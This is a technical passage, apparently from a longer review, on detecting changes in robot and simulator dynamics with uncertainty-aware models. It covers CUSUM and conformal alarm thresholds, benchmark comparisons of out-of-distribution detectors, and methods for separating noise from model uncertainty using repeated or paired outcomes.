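The test above looks for a particular shift in a particular direction. To look for any change, an alarm can accumulate the squared normalised residual $z^2$ instead:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t^2-b),$$

where $b$ is the slack. Alegre and colleagues use what amounts to this test when they have no model of the new dynamics. They compare how likely the observed state is under the current model and under an imaginary one with the same variance, whose mean they place $\delta$ standard deviations from the observed state. For one coordinate, the logarithm of the ratio is $(z^2-\delta^2)/2$, so their slack is $\delta^2$. The classical false-alarm bound doesn't carry over directly, because the imaginary mean moves with every observation, so there is no fixed alternative distribution.

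When the predicted variance is correct, $z^2$ averages 1 per coordinate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) proves that, for a linear system with Gaussian residuals, the total stays bounded in mean square if the slack exceeds the number of measurements. According to the paper, small changes in $z^2$ can make the total diverge if the slack is only slightly larger than that number.

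Suppose the slack is 1.1 and the ensemble predicts a variance of 0.032, which is 20% too low. This error is hard to notice from the one-step alarm, whose false alarm rate rises only from 1% to 2.1%. But $z^2$ averages 1.25, so the total grows by 0.15 per step on average. It passes a threshold of 50 after roughly 300 steps, and a higher threshold would only delay the false alarm.

A variance that is too high can permanently prevent this test from detecting a change. After the wheel wears down, $z^2$ averages $(0.04+0.04)/0.04=2$ with the correct variance and $(0.04+0.04)/0.13=0.62$ with the inflated one. Because 0.62 is below the slack, the test subtracts more than it adds on average, so evidence doesn't build up however long the cart keeps landing short. The signed test with the same inflated variance needed only 45 steps to detect the wear.

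Because their models are estimates, Alegre and colleagues begin monitoring after a warm-up period, whose length depends on the ensemble's disagreement, and set a very high threshold of 100. But low disagreement doesn't show that the predicted variance is right. On a simulated half-cheetah, their method treated a new headwind as the old environment. They attribute this to the wind barely changing the transitions, but a predicted variance that was too high would have produced the same outcome.

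A mismatch alarm based on raw errors does not use the predicted variance, but choosing its slack is still a problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) ran a CUSUM on the average distance between sampled predictions and the observed state. They report one slack and one threshold for seven simulated systems, and the alarm fired at roughly 10% of normal time points. They suggest that more tuning might help a little, but they expect that a real improvement would need a different approach.

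### Calibrating the threshold on held-out data

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold without relying on the predicted variance being right. The operator records $n$ normal transitions that the ensemble did not train on, computes the alarm's score for each, and sorts the scores. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 999 scores and $\alpha=1\%$, this is the 990th. If the next normal score is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking above the threshold. The argument holds for any score, including one based on a bad variance.

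If the ensemble predicts a variance of 0.01 everywhere, calibration raises the threshold on the normalised residual from 2.576 to about 5.15. The alarm again fires at a raw residual of 0.515 and detects 66% of the shifted landings. Calibration therefore fully corrects for a variance that is wrong by the same factor everywhere.

Conformal calibration can't correct the predicted variance when the factor by which it is wrong varies. Suppose the true variance is 0.04 on the whole track, but the ensemble predicts 0.13 on the left half and 0.01 on the right half, and the cart spends equal time on each. The conformal threshold is then about 4.65.

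| | Left half (predicts 0.13) | Right half (predicts 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms at 2.576 | 0.0003% | 20% |
| Detection of the 0.6 shift at 2.576 | 5% | 96% |
| False alarms at 4.65 | practically none | 2% |
| Detection of the 0.6 shift at 4.65 | practically none | 75% |

The false-alarm rate averages exactly the target of 1%, but it is 2% in the right half and almost zero in the left. The right half's noisy scores have raised the threshold for both halves, so the alarm now misses even the few changes it used to catch on the left.

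A separate threshold for each half would restore 66% detection in both. Each threshold needs its own calibration data, and a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 scores per region, because with fewer the formula puts the threshold above the highest recorded score. Even with separate thresholds, a shared bias can make the alarm miss changes in one direction. With the bias of 0.3 and a regional threshold, the alarm detects 75% of landings that become 0.6 shorter but only 1% of those that become 0.6 further, the same as its false-alarm rate. Subtracting the region's average signed residual first would correct this.

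In the later of their two papers, Mittag and colleagues set thresholds at the 95th percentile of held-out normal scores. Nearly all their detectors then gave false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, although normal scores could drift during an episode. Comparing each score with the normal range for its own time step, instead of a single range for the whole episode, shortened the detection delay by 16 steps for changes of medium severity.

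The threshold rule also affects detection. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's threshold was the highest score on held-out normal transitions, and its alarms took 272 steps on average, out of at most 334. Using the highest of $n$ scores sets the false-alarm rate to $1/(n+1)$, so the alarm becomes less sensitive as the calibration set grows. On the cart, the highest of 1,000 normal scores would typically be about 3.3, giving a 39% detection rate for the 0.6 shift. With 10,000 scores, the highest would be about 3.9 and the detection rate would fall to 19%.

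Too little calibration data can also make an alarm unreliable. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) studies alarms for a change in variance when the normal variance is estimated. Smaller calibration sets made very early false alarms more likely, and widening the limits to prevent them could leave a real change undetected for the whole planned monitoring period.

Calibrating an alarm on normal data can guarantee only how often normal transitions set it off. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guaranteed detection rate from a conformal threshold on the errors of five generative networks. Their calibration set contains no changed transitions, so the claim also requires changed transitions to produce errors at least as large as normal ones, an assumption that fails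 when noise falls. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, describe this kind of detector as sensitive to a misspecified model. That is true of its detection rate, but the guarantee on its average false-alarm rate holds even when the model is misspecified, as long as the scores are exchangeable.

### Dependence between steps

Prashant and colleagues collect their calibration errors along consecutive steps, as a robot's operator usually would. These errors may not be exchangeable with those from a later run. Suppose a draught doubles the standard deviation of the cart's noise all day on one day in ten, while the ensemble always predicts a variance of 0.04.

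If the operator calibrates on landings from many different days, the threshold is 3.36 and the false-alarm rate averages 1%, with 0.08% on still days and 9.3% on draughty ones. If the operator instead uses 999 consecutive landings from a single day, they all share the same weather, so the threshold depends on whether that day was still or draughty. The day is probably still, which gives a threshold of about 2.58 and a long-run false-alarm rate of 2.9%. A draughty day gives a threshold of about 5.15 and a long-run rate of 0.1%.

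Dependence also changes how false alarms are spread across runs. With independent steps and a 1% rate, a 100-step run has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In the draught example with a threshold of 3.36, the average rate per step is the same, but only 17% of 100-step runs contain a false alarm. Most runs on still days have none, while runs on draughty days average about nine, and an operator could easily mistake these for a fault.

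To control false alarms over whole runs, an operator can calibrate on one score per run, such as the highest CUSUM value. If the runs are exchangeable, the guarantee applies to the chance of any false alarm during a new run, even when steps within the run depend on each other. This requires far more data. Guaranteeing a 1% rate per run takes at least 99 normal runs, and with 20 runs the lowest rate the method can guarantee is one run in 21.

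## What have tests of mismatch detectors shown when transitions are random?

The figures in the last section come from calculations on the cart. Researchers have also tested mismatch detectors on simulated robots and simple games, usually under the name *out-of-distribution detection*. In most of these tests the normal transitions were deterministic, so there was no aleatoric uncertainty to separate from epistemic uncertainty.

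Many of the results use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen step from after the change a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a high value on a system with uniform noise doesn't show that one threshold would work in both calm and windy places.

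### The first detectors

An early detector for reinforcement learning used only epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) scored how uncertain a network was about the agent's actions, and tested this in a small grid world. In one version, the score was the variance between the outputs of a network's several output layers. According to Chobanov's Edinburgh master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the alarm threshold was the average score on the training data plus one standard deviation.

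That threshold is low. If the five outputs at each input were independent Gaussian draws with the same true variance everywhere, about 15% of familiar inputs would exceed it by chance. Like the disagreement term, the score does not use the observed next state.

Danesh and Fern compared predictions with outcomes instead. Their main model is a recurrent quantile network, which keeps a memory of past observations and produces random samples of the next one without assuming Gaussian noise. Five networks each draw eight samples $\hat s_i$, and the score is the average absolute distance to the observed state:

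$$A=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\lVert s'-\hat s_i\rVert_1 .$$

Danesh and Fern tested the detector on seven simulated systems with eight kinds of change. Four kinds corrupted the sensors, and four altered the dynamics, for example by adding wind or changing gravity. The detector's AUROC, averaged over the systems, was 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.83 for changed dynamics. A similar network that predicted a single value scored 0.78 on changed dynamics, and they attribute the difference to modelling aleatoric uncertainty.

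Using five networks instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87. Danesh and Fern attribute this to epistemic uncertainty, but the score does not separate the spread between networks from the spread within each one. Averaging could have produced the same gain by reducing the errors of individual networks. They also did not measure how well the ensemble captured epistemic uncertainty.

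Even when the networks are perfect, noise can raise the score more than a fault does. On the calm stretch of the cart's track, a sample and the real landing each have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average distance between them is 0.23. A fault that shifts every landing by 0.6 raises that average to 0.60. On the windy stretch, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average is 1.13 without any fault.

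Noise with two modes is also a problem. At the raised joint that stops the cart 1.0 short half the time, about half of the samples fall in the wrong cluster, so the average distance is 0.61. The joint therefore looks about as abnormal as the 0.6 fault does on the calm stretch, even though it is predicted perfectly. Chobanov made this objection in general terms.

### PEDM and its anomaly score

PEDM was the first of these detectors to use a PETS-style ensemble. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that it outperformed existing baselines at detection. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* reports that PEDM performed best on almost all of four new tasks with altered dynamics, such as a half-cheetah under different gravity, and tied with the quantile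 detector on Danesh and Fern's tasks.

Later descriptions of the anomaly score disagree on a detail that matters when transitions are random. Let $\hat s_{m,k}$ be the $k$-th of $K$ states drawn from member $m$. Mittag and colleagues describe the score as the smallest error among all the draws, while Chobanov describes an average over each member's draws, followed by a minimum over members:

$$A_{\text{nearest}}=\min_{m,k}\lVert s'-\hat s_{m,k}\rVert^2,\qquad A_{\text{average}}=\min_m\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert s'-\hat s_{m,k}\rVert^2 .$$

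With many draws, the first version behaves much like the negative log-likelihood, so a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the calm stretch should give about 6% on the windy one.

The second version behaves very differently. For one coordinate and many draws, each member's average approaches

$$(s'-\mu_m)^2+\sigma_m^2 .$$

A larger predicted variance now raises the score. If the members agree and predict the right noise, the 1% threshold on the calm stretch is about 0.31. On the windy stretch, the variance alone adds 1 to the score, so the alarm fires at every step. Anyone using PEDM on a noisy system should check which version the code implements.

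Neither version separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The members' means and variances both affect the draws, but the detector outputs a single number, which doesn't show whether noise, epistemic uncertainty or a fault made it large.

### Noise that appears only as a fault

Chobanov points out that the quantile detector and PEDM were both tested only in deterministic environments. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume deterministic environments in a later evaluation of PEDM, *Can you trust your Agent?*

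In that study, a robot arm picked up a box and carried it to a target. The changes included a heavier box, a larger one and a sphere. PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.90, the same as a method that only measured how far each state lay from the nearest training state. Haider and colleagues also tested whether the alarm came early enough to prevent drops. They replayed each failed episode, stopping the robot at earlier and earlier steps until it no longer dropped the object. PEDM warned in time for 65% of the preventable drops, but its false-positive rate was 81%. The test counted alarms about real but harmless changes as false, so the 81% doesn't measure how often PEDM wrongly detected a mismatch.

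Some benchmarks with deterministic normal transitions add noise only as a fault to be detected. Danesh and Fern add Gaussian noise to the sensors as one of their changes, and in some tasks they simulate wind by cancelling a share of the agent's left or right actions. A detector that treats any random deviation as abnormal can do well on such tests, but would raise constant false alarms beside the windy loading door.

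*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* takes a step towards noisy systems. It criticises earlier benchmarks for using noise that is independent from step to step, since a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in every image. In its new tests, the noise is independent at first and then becomes correlated:

$$Y_t=0.95\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t .$$

One set of tests adds this noise to the observations and another adds it to the state, which makes the transitions random. The paper reports that the leading detectors, including PEDM, could not identify the change.

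The cart shows how a residual alarm can miss this change. Suppose the position sensor has independent errors with variance $v$. The model predicts the next reading from the current one, so the residual contains two sensor errors, which together contribute a variance of $2v$. Once the errors follow the equation above, each reading's error variance eventually grows to about $10v$. But successive errors are now nearly equal and mostly cancel in the residual, so their contribution falls from $2v$ to about $1.03v$.

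Correlated noise in the cart's movement can be equally hard to detect. If its variance stays at 0.04, each residual has the same distribution as with independent noise, but after ten steps the standard deviation of the accumulated error is 1.84 instead of 0.63.

The paper's own detector, DEXTER, does not use a dynamics model. It splits each state coordinate's time series into windows and computes hundreds of statistics for each window, including correlations over time. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that gives high scores to points that are easy to separate from the rest. The paper reports that DEXTER reliably detected the correlated noise. This is good evidence that one-step prediction errors omit useful information, but it isn't evidence about how an ensemble should divide its variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

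### A master's thesis on random transitions

Chobanov set out to test detection directly in noisy and non-deterministic environments. His detector hides parts of a short recorded trajectory and uses a neural network to fill them in. It leaves a few states in the middle visible to constrain the reconstruction, which is meant to help when several futures are possible. The detector signals a change if the reconstruction error falls in a range that was rare on normal validation data.

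In the main test of random transitions, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Each move goes in the opposite direction with probability $p$, and the agent's observed position is wrong 10% of the time. The change the detector must catch is a 90-degree rotation of every action, so "up" becomes "left". The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of changed trajectories the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were right. A perfect score is 1.

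| Probability of a reversed move | F1 score on changed trajectories |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 |

The detector correctly classified about 99% of normal trajectories as normal. Chobanov attributes the low score at 0.4 to the agent's moves reversing almost half the time, which tends to keep it near one spot with or without the rotation. He suspects that a training or data problem caused the dip at 0.2, so the other scores might also change if he retrained the networks.

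He also added sensor noise to two control tasks. In one, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a noise standard deviation of up to 0.01 in the position reading, the F1 score was around 0.97 when the engine lost more than a quarter of its force. With the strongest noise, a standard deviation of 0.05, the score never exceeded about 0.4 for a weakened engine. This drop is plausible because losing a quarter of the force changes the car's speed by 0.00025 per step, which shifts its position by roughly 0.09 over the 27 steps that the network reconstructs. That shift is about nine times a standard deviation of 0.01 but less than twice one of 0.05.

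On the other task, balancing a pole, the detector missed changes in gravity and most reductions in the pole's length. Chobanov suggests that these changes hardly affected how the agent behaved.

The thesis acknowledges that the detector can't recognise a change in the randomness itself. If reversed moves become more common, for example, every resulting trajectory was already possible before the change. A CUSUM on the likelihood ratio can detect this kind of change if the monitor observes every move. If $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the CUSUM gains about 0.15 per move on average, so it would take about 45 moves to reach the earlier threshold of 6.9.

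These are the most direct early tests of detection under random transitions, but they come from a single student project with small environments. Chobanov did not run PEDM or the quantile detector on the same tasks, so the results don't show how well an ensemble would have performed.

### Detectors from 2025

Prashant and colleagues distinguish two situations that should trigger a warning: the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training, or the environment's transition function has changed. This is close to the distinction between a disagreement alarm and a residual alarm. They criticise PEDM's approach for being unable to identify unfamiliar states as a cause of a warning.

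Their own detector learns the transition distribution with conditional variational autoencoders, generative networks that can represent outcomes with several modes. This removes PEDM's Gaussian assumption, which would help at the cart's raised joint. But the conformal threshold applies to the prediction error, and a large error could come from either of the two situations.

DEEDEE, from Aljaafari and colleagues, reduces DEXTER's 794 statistics to two. For each coordinate and each window of $w$ steps, it computes the average value and a similarity between the latest value $x_w$ and the earlier ones:

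$$k=c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $c$ and $\ell$ are scaling constants. An isolation forest for each coordinate scores the pair, and DEEDEE averages the scores. Aljaafari and colleagues report an accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong baselines with roughly 600 times less computation.

Noise directly affects the second statistic. If the values in a window are independent with variance $v$, the sum averages $2(w-1)v$, so stronger noise lowers the similarity. DEEDEE can therefore respond to a loose bearing that scatters the cart's landings. It could also respond to a windy stretch that was rare in training, even if a dynamics model would predict the wind correctly.

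A robot's movements depend on its commands, but Mittag and colleagues found that adding the action to their own detector raised the AUROC by only 0.010. They point out that the controllers in their tests nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information. A robot that replans as its goals change would be a harder test for DEEDEE, which ignores actions.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tasks

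OOD-RL-Bench (July 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change, all in a simulated lunar lander. It also exposed a weakness in how earlier studies computed AUROC. Prediction errors often rise during an episode, so if a change starts partway through, the steps after it get higher scores even if the change has no effect. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the benchmark compared each changed step with the same time step of a matching normal run. Danesh and Fern compared steps within the same trajectory, so this rise may have affected their figures.

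In their November 2026 follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues extended the benchmark to 15 detectors and six tasks, with ten trained controllers per task. They added a little process noise to three of the tasks, in both the normal and the changed runs. The study is therefore one of the few comparisons that test a PETS-style ensemble where random transitions are part of normal behavior.

The table shows the AUROC for three of the detectors. "Single network" is one deterministic network, scored by its standardised residual. "Disagreement" is the average standard deviation of the predictions across a bootstrapped ensemble, and it does not use the observed next state.

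| Task | Process noise added | Single network | PEDM | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | no | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.829 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | no | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.823 |
| *Breakout* | no | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| Half-cheetah | yes | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| Ant | yes | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.912 |
| Humanoid | yes | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.909 |
| Average | | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.864 |

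On average, PEDM, which uses an ensemble and predicted variances, scored only 0.006 higher than a single network. The gain came entirely from the three tasks with process noise, where PEDM led by 0.014 to 0.023. Modelling the noise could explain this, but so could the continuous actions and ground contact that those tasks also have. Running the same tasks with and without the noise would show whether the noise is responsible.

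The averages overstate how well the disagreement detector works, because they cover only the four kinds of change that worked on every task, and three of those alter the recorded observations. Corrupted observations give the networks unfamiliar inputs, which is what disagreement can detect. The fourth is a stuck actuator, which repeats an old action or holds part of it fixed.

Results for other changes separate the detectors much more clearly. In "scaled movement", each change of state becomes larger than it should be.

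| Change | Single network | PEDM | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, scaled movement | 0.868 | 0.948 | 0.587 |
| Lunar lander, scaled movement | 0.686 | 0.790 | 0.536 |
| Lunar lander, delayed observations | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.518 |
| *Breakout*, scaled movement | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.843 |

In the first three rows, disagreement was not much better than chance. *Breakout* was the exception, probably because the change drove the game into unusual states. A simple measure of how far each state lay from the normal average, without a dynamics model, scored 0.835 there.

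None of these four results comes from a task with process noise. Scaled movement made the half-cheetah, ant and humanoid simulations numerically unstable, so Mittag and colleagues left it out. On the noisy tasks, only the stuck actuator changed a command's actual effect.

### Cancelling noise by running the model backwards

The main subject of the November study was the forwards-and-backwards detector mentioned earlier, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). It trains one network to predict the change from $s$ to $s'$ and another to predict the change back, then compares the log-likelihoods of the two predictions. Any difficulty in predicting normal transitions was supposed to affect both directions and cancel, leaving only the effect of the fault.

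The fault would also cancel out on the cart. The forward network predicts a movement of $a$ and the backward network a movement of $-a$, so if the cart lands 0.6 short, the residuals are −0.6 and +0.6. Both have the same likelihood, so the difference between their likelihoods is zero whether the cart is healthy or not. Real networks and more complex systems are less symmetrical, but Mittag and colleagues also suspect that correlation between the two residuals limits how much the comparison adds.

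ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. To find out why, Mittag and colleagues removed only the backward network, and the AUROC did not change significantly. The forward-only version raised alarms about two steps sooner and did better on a second accuracy measure, so they recommend it over the full detector.

Unlike a probabilistic ensemble, the forward-only version uses one network and a single covariance matrix for all inputs, so it has no disagreement term and can't predict more noise in one place than in another. Its scores were averaged over 20 steps and PEDM's were not, so its success doesn't show that disagreement and input-dependent noise are useless. At the middle level of severity, this averaging alone raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, a gain about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM. A fair test of the ensemble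 would apply the same averaging and drift correction to PEDM's scores.

### Sending noise and changed dynamics to different responses

As well as raising an alarm, TRIAGE (March 2026) responds differently to sensor noise than to a shift in the dynamics. It calls one of its signals "epistemic", but that signal compares predictions with observed transitions. This makes it a form of residual, unlike disagreement among ensemble members, which can be computed before the outcome is known.

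The difference matters when transitions are random because residuals stay large where transitions are noisy, even when the model has nothing left to learn, as with the noisy television. Comparing TRIAGE with a single total-uncertainty signal can show whether treating the two kinds of fault differently helps, but not whether an ensemble's noise and disagreement terms divide the variance correctly.

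### Which results test the split?

The comparison between disagreement and PEDM comes closest to testing the two uncertainty terms separately, because it isolates disagreement. It supports using disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar inputs but not of changed dynamics. However, it doesn't test the noise term, and it doesn't establish whether noise inflates the disagreement, since none of the tasks had calm and windy regions with equal amounts of data.

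The other results for PEDM and the quantile detector come from tests of whole detectors. AUROC stays the same if every predicted variance is wrong by the same factor, even a large one. For example, if every predicted variance were four times too large, every normalised residual would be half as large, but the ranking of the steps wouldn't change. DEXTER, DEEDEE and Chobanov's detector have no ensemble variance to split.

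A direct test would compare the noise term with a known noise variance, then measure false alarms where that variance is high and detection where it is low. Mittag and colleagues set the process noise in their simulations, so they could make the first comparison by checking that noise against the variances that PEDM's members predict.

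## How can the split be checked when the true noise is unknown?

In a simulator, the experimenter sets the noise, but the operator of a real robot has only recorded outcomes, usually one for each state and action. These outcomes are not enough to check how an ensemble divides its variance between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose two ensembles predict the same average landing for the cart and the same total variance, but divide that variance differently.

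| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise term | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Disagreement term | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 95% interval for one landing | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| Predicted variance of the difference between two landings from the same start | 0.08 | 0.26 |

If A has many members and their means follow a Gaussian, its mixture is the same distribution as B's, so every score that uses one landing per input, such as the NLL or the share of landings inside the 95% interval, is the same for both. Conformal thresholds also use one landing per input, so they can't check the split either.

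The ensembles differ only in what they imply about a second landing from the same start. If the first landing is 0.5 beyond the prediction, A implies that the second will be about 0.35 beyond the prediction on average, because part of the miss was probably an error in the predicted mean, while B leaves the prediction unchanged.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-rays that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't. With one doctor's opinion per X-ray, the records look the same in both cases. With two independent opinions per X-ray, the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

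Calibration is still useful to someone who chooses an action from the prediction alone. *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024) explains that they can't do better than to treat calibrated predictions as the true probabilities. But an operator deciding whether to collect more data also needs to know how much of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

### Repeating the same step

The most direct check is to return the system to the same state, apply the same action, and record what happens $K$ times. The sample variance

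$$\hat\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\bar y)^2$$

is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance. It doesn't use the ensemble's predictions, so a shared bias can't inflate it.

Suppose an ensemble estimates the cart's noise variance at 0.13, but the operator suspects it is 0.04. With 18 landings, a cut-off of about 0.065 on the sample variance tells the two values apart with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. Reducing both chances to 1% takes 34 landings. Five landings are too few, because a cut-off that wrongly rejects 0.04 only 5% of the time would detect a true variance of 0.13 just 57% of the time. These figures assume Gaussian noise.

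The same landings also reveal the bias. The average of the 18 landings has a standard error of 0.047, so an error of 0.3 in the predicted mean is more than six standard errors.

The repeats can come from different starts. If the noise is the same along the track, 17 pairs of landings from 17 different starts give as much information about its variance as 18 landings from one start. If the noise varies, a separate network can learn it. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) suggest training this network on the sample variances from repeated outcomes and another to predict the squared error on held-out data, then subtracting the noise estimate from the error estimate. For the cart, this gives 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, the squared bias that the disagreement term misses.

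Where repeats are impossible, one suggestion is to use the instrument's known error margin, or to set the noise to zero and treat the whole error as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. On the windy stretch, that bound would stay above 1 no matter how well the ensemble had learned the average landing.

A small prediction error doesn't prove that the model has learned the dynamics. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) that a prediction can be right by luck where data are scarce. Five networks might happen to predict correctly how far a robot skids in the unexplored corner.

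Resets are exact in most simulators but not on real hardware. If the cart's starting position varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 and this isn't corrected for, the variance of the landing positions rises from 0.04 to 0.0425. The effect can be much larger near a contact. If the wheel always catches when the cart starts on one side of a point and never when it starts on the other, a tiny variation in the starting position can make a predictable jump look like noise.

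### Hidden variables and resets

Whether two trials count as repeats depends on what stays the same between resets. Suppose the ensemble has again learned a variance of 0.13, and the operator wants to know where the extra 0.09 comes from. Multiplying the residuals from two repeats can help. If each residual is a common error $b$ plus independent, zero-mean noise, the product averages to $b^2$.

| Source of the extra 0.09 | Variance among repeats | Average product of residuals, two resets | Average product of residuals, two successive steps |
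|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger random noise | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared bias of 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Friction shifts landings by ±0.3, fixed across all resets | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Friction shifts landings by ±0.3, changes at each reset and then stays fixed | 0.13 | 0 | 0.09 |

An operator who does all the repeats in one afternoon can't distinguish a shared bias from friction that stays fixed throughout. Repeating the test on other days would help, because the friction would sometimes shift the landings in the opposite direction.

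Friction that changes at each reset is more misleading, because the repeats appear to confirm the noise term of 0.13 even though the ensemble would still understate the error over many steps. This problem is visible only in the successive steps of a run. If a hidden variable stays constant until after the tests, repeating them any number of times cannot show what will happen when it changes.

### Predicting pairs of outcomes

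Repeated outcomes can also be used in training. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to predict two independent outcomes for the same input, and the model can use the first outcome to predict the second. If the model already predicts the true distribution, the first outcome doesn't help, so the amount it does help measures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

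Suppose half the joints in a track catch the cart's wheel 90% of the time and the other half catch it 10% of the time, but the model can't tell them apart. It predicts a 50% chance of a catch. After one catch, the chance that the same joint catches the wheel again is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Johnson and colleagues define the *cheat-corrected variance* as

$$V(y)=p(y)\,\bigl[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\bigr],$$

where $p(y\mid y)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ after seeing it once. Here $V$ is $0.5\times(0.82-0.5)=0.16$, which is exactly the variance of the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, around the prediction of 0.5. If every joint caught the wheel half the time, $V$ would be zero.

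If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ provably equals the average squared error of its predicted probabilities across the inputs it treats alike. For example, a value of 0.0005 means that the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. Another method, for outcomes with only two possible values, works even when the model is not calibrated. It needs a held-out set of pairs but no assumptions about the process. The demonstration used a million pairs, and the guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

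The experiments used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The harder version added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares the estimated epistemic variance with the actual squared error.

| Method | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
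| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network with a Gaussian-process output | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder images, but its estimate did not change. Its ordinary calibration error was about 0.03 on both versions, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues used pairs to handle a hidden variable. They trained a model to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch, which was visible in the model's input only half the time. Both paths in each training pair came from episodes with the patch in the same place. Uncertainty about the patch's location therefore counted as epistemic, and the method rejected paths across the lake whenever the patch was hidden. If the patch had moved between the two paths, the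 same uncertainty would have looked like random variation in the experts' choices.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to $k$ outcomes per input. Their model predicts a mixture of possible outcome distributions, as an ensemble does. It is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur in the proportions the mixture gives. The model's aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over those inputs. As with pair prediction, the guarantee does not apply to individual inputs.

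Increasing the number of outcomes per input, $k$, brings the model closer to full higher-order calibration, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$. Two outcomes per input are enough for some measures of uncertainty, including $4p(1-p)$, which is four times the variance of a two-valued outcome. The method can also correct an existing model without retraining it, by sorting inputs into groups and recording which sets of outcomes occur in each group.

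The data requirement grows quickly with the number of possible outcomes. Under the paper's bound, about 1,000 pairs per group are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence when there are two possible outcomes, and about 8,200 when there are ten. With five observed outcomes per input instead of two, the figure for ten possible outcomes rises to about 278,000. Fewer may be enough in practice. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimates became more accurate as $k$, the number of observed outcomes per input, grew, with a clear gain beyond pairs.

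### Do the guarantees carry over to continuous states?

Both sets of guarantees are for discrete outcomes. Dividing each coordinate of a six-dimensional state into ten bins would make the outcomes discrete, but there would be a million of them, far too many for the bounds above. A later application, *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, also concerns classification, and uses these predictors to decide which queries to send to a more expensive model.

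The part that concerns variances does carry over. For two landings $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the same start, with independent noise,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\right]=\sigma_*^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y_1-\bar\mu)(y_2-\bar\mu)\bigr]=(f-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

Neither equation requires Gaussian noise or discrete outcomes. An operator can therefore collect pairs at many inputs, compare the average of the first quantity with the noise term, and use the second quantity to test the disagreement term.

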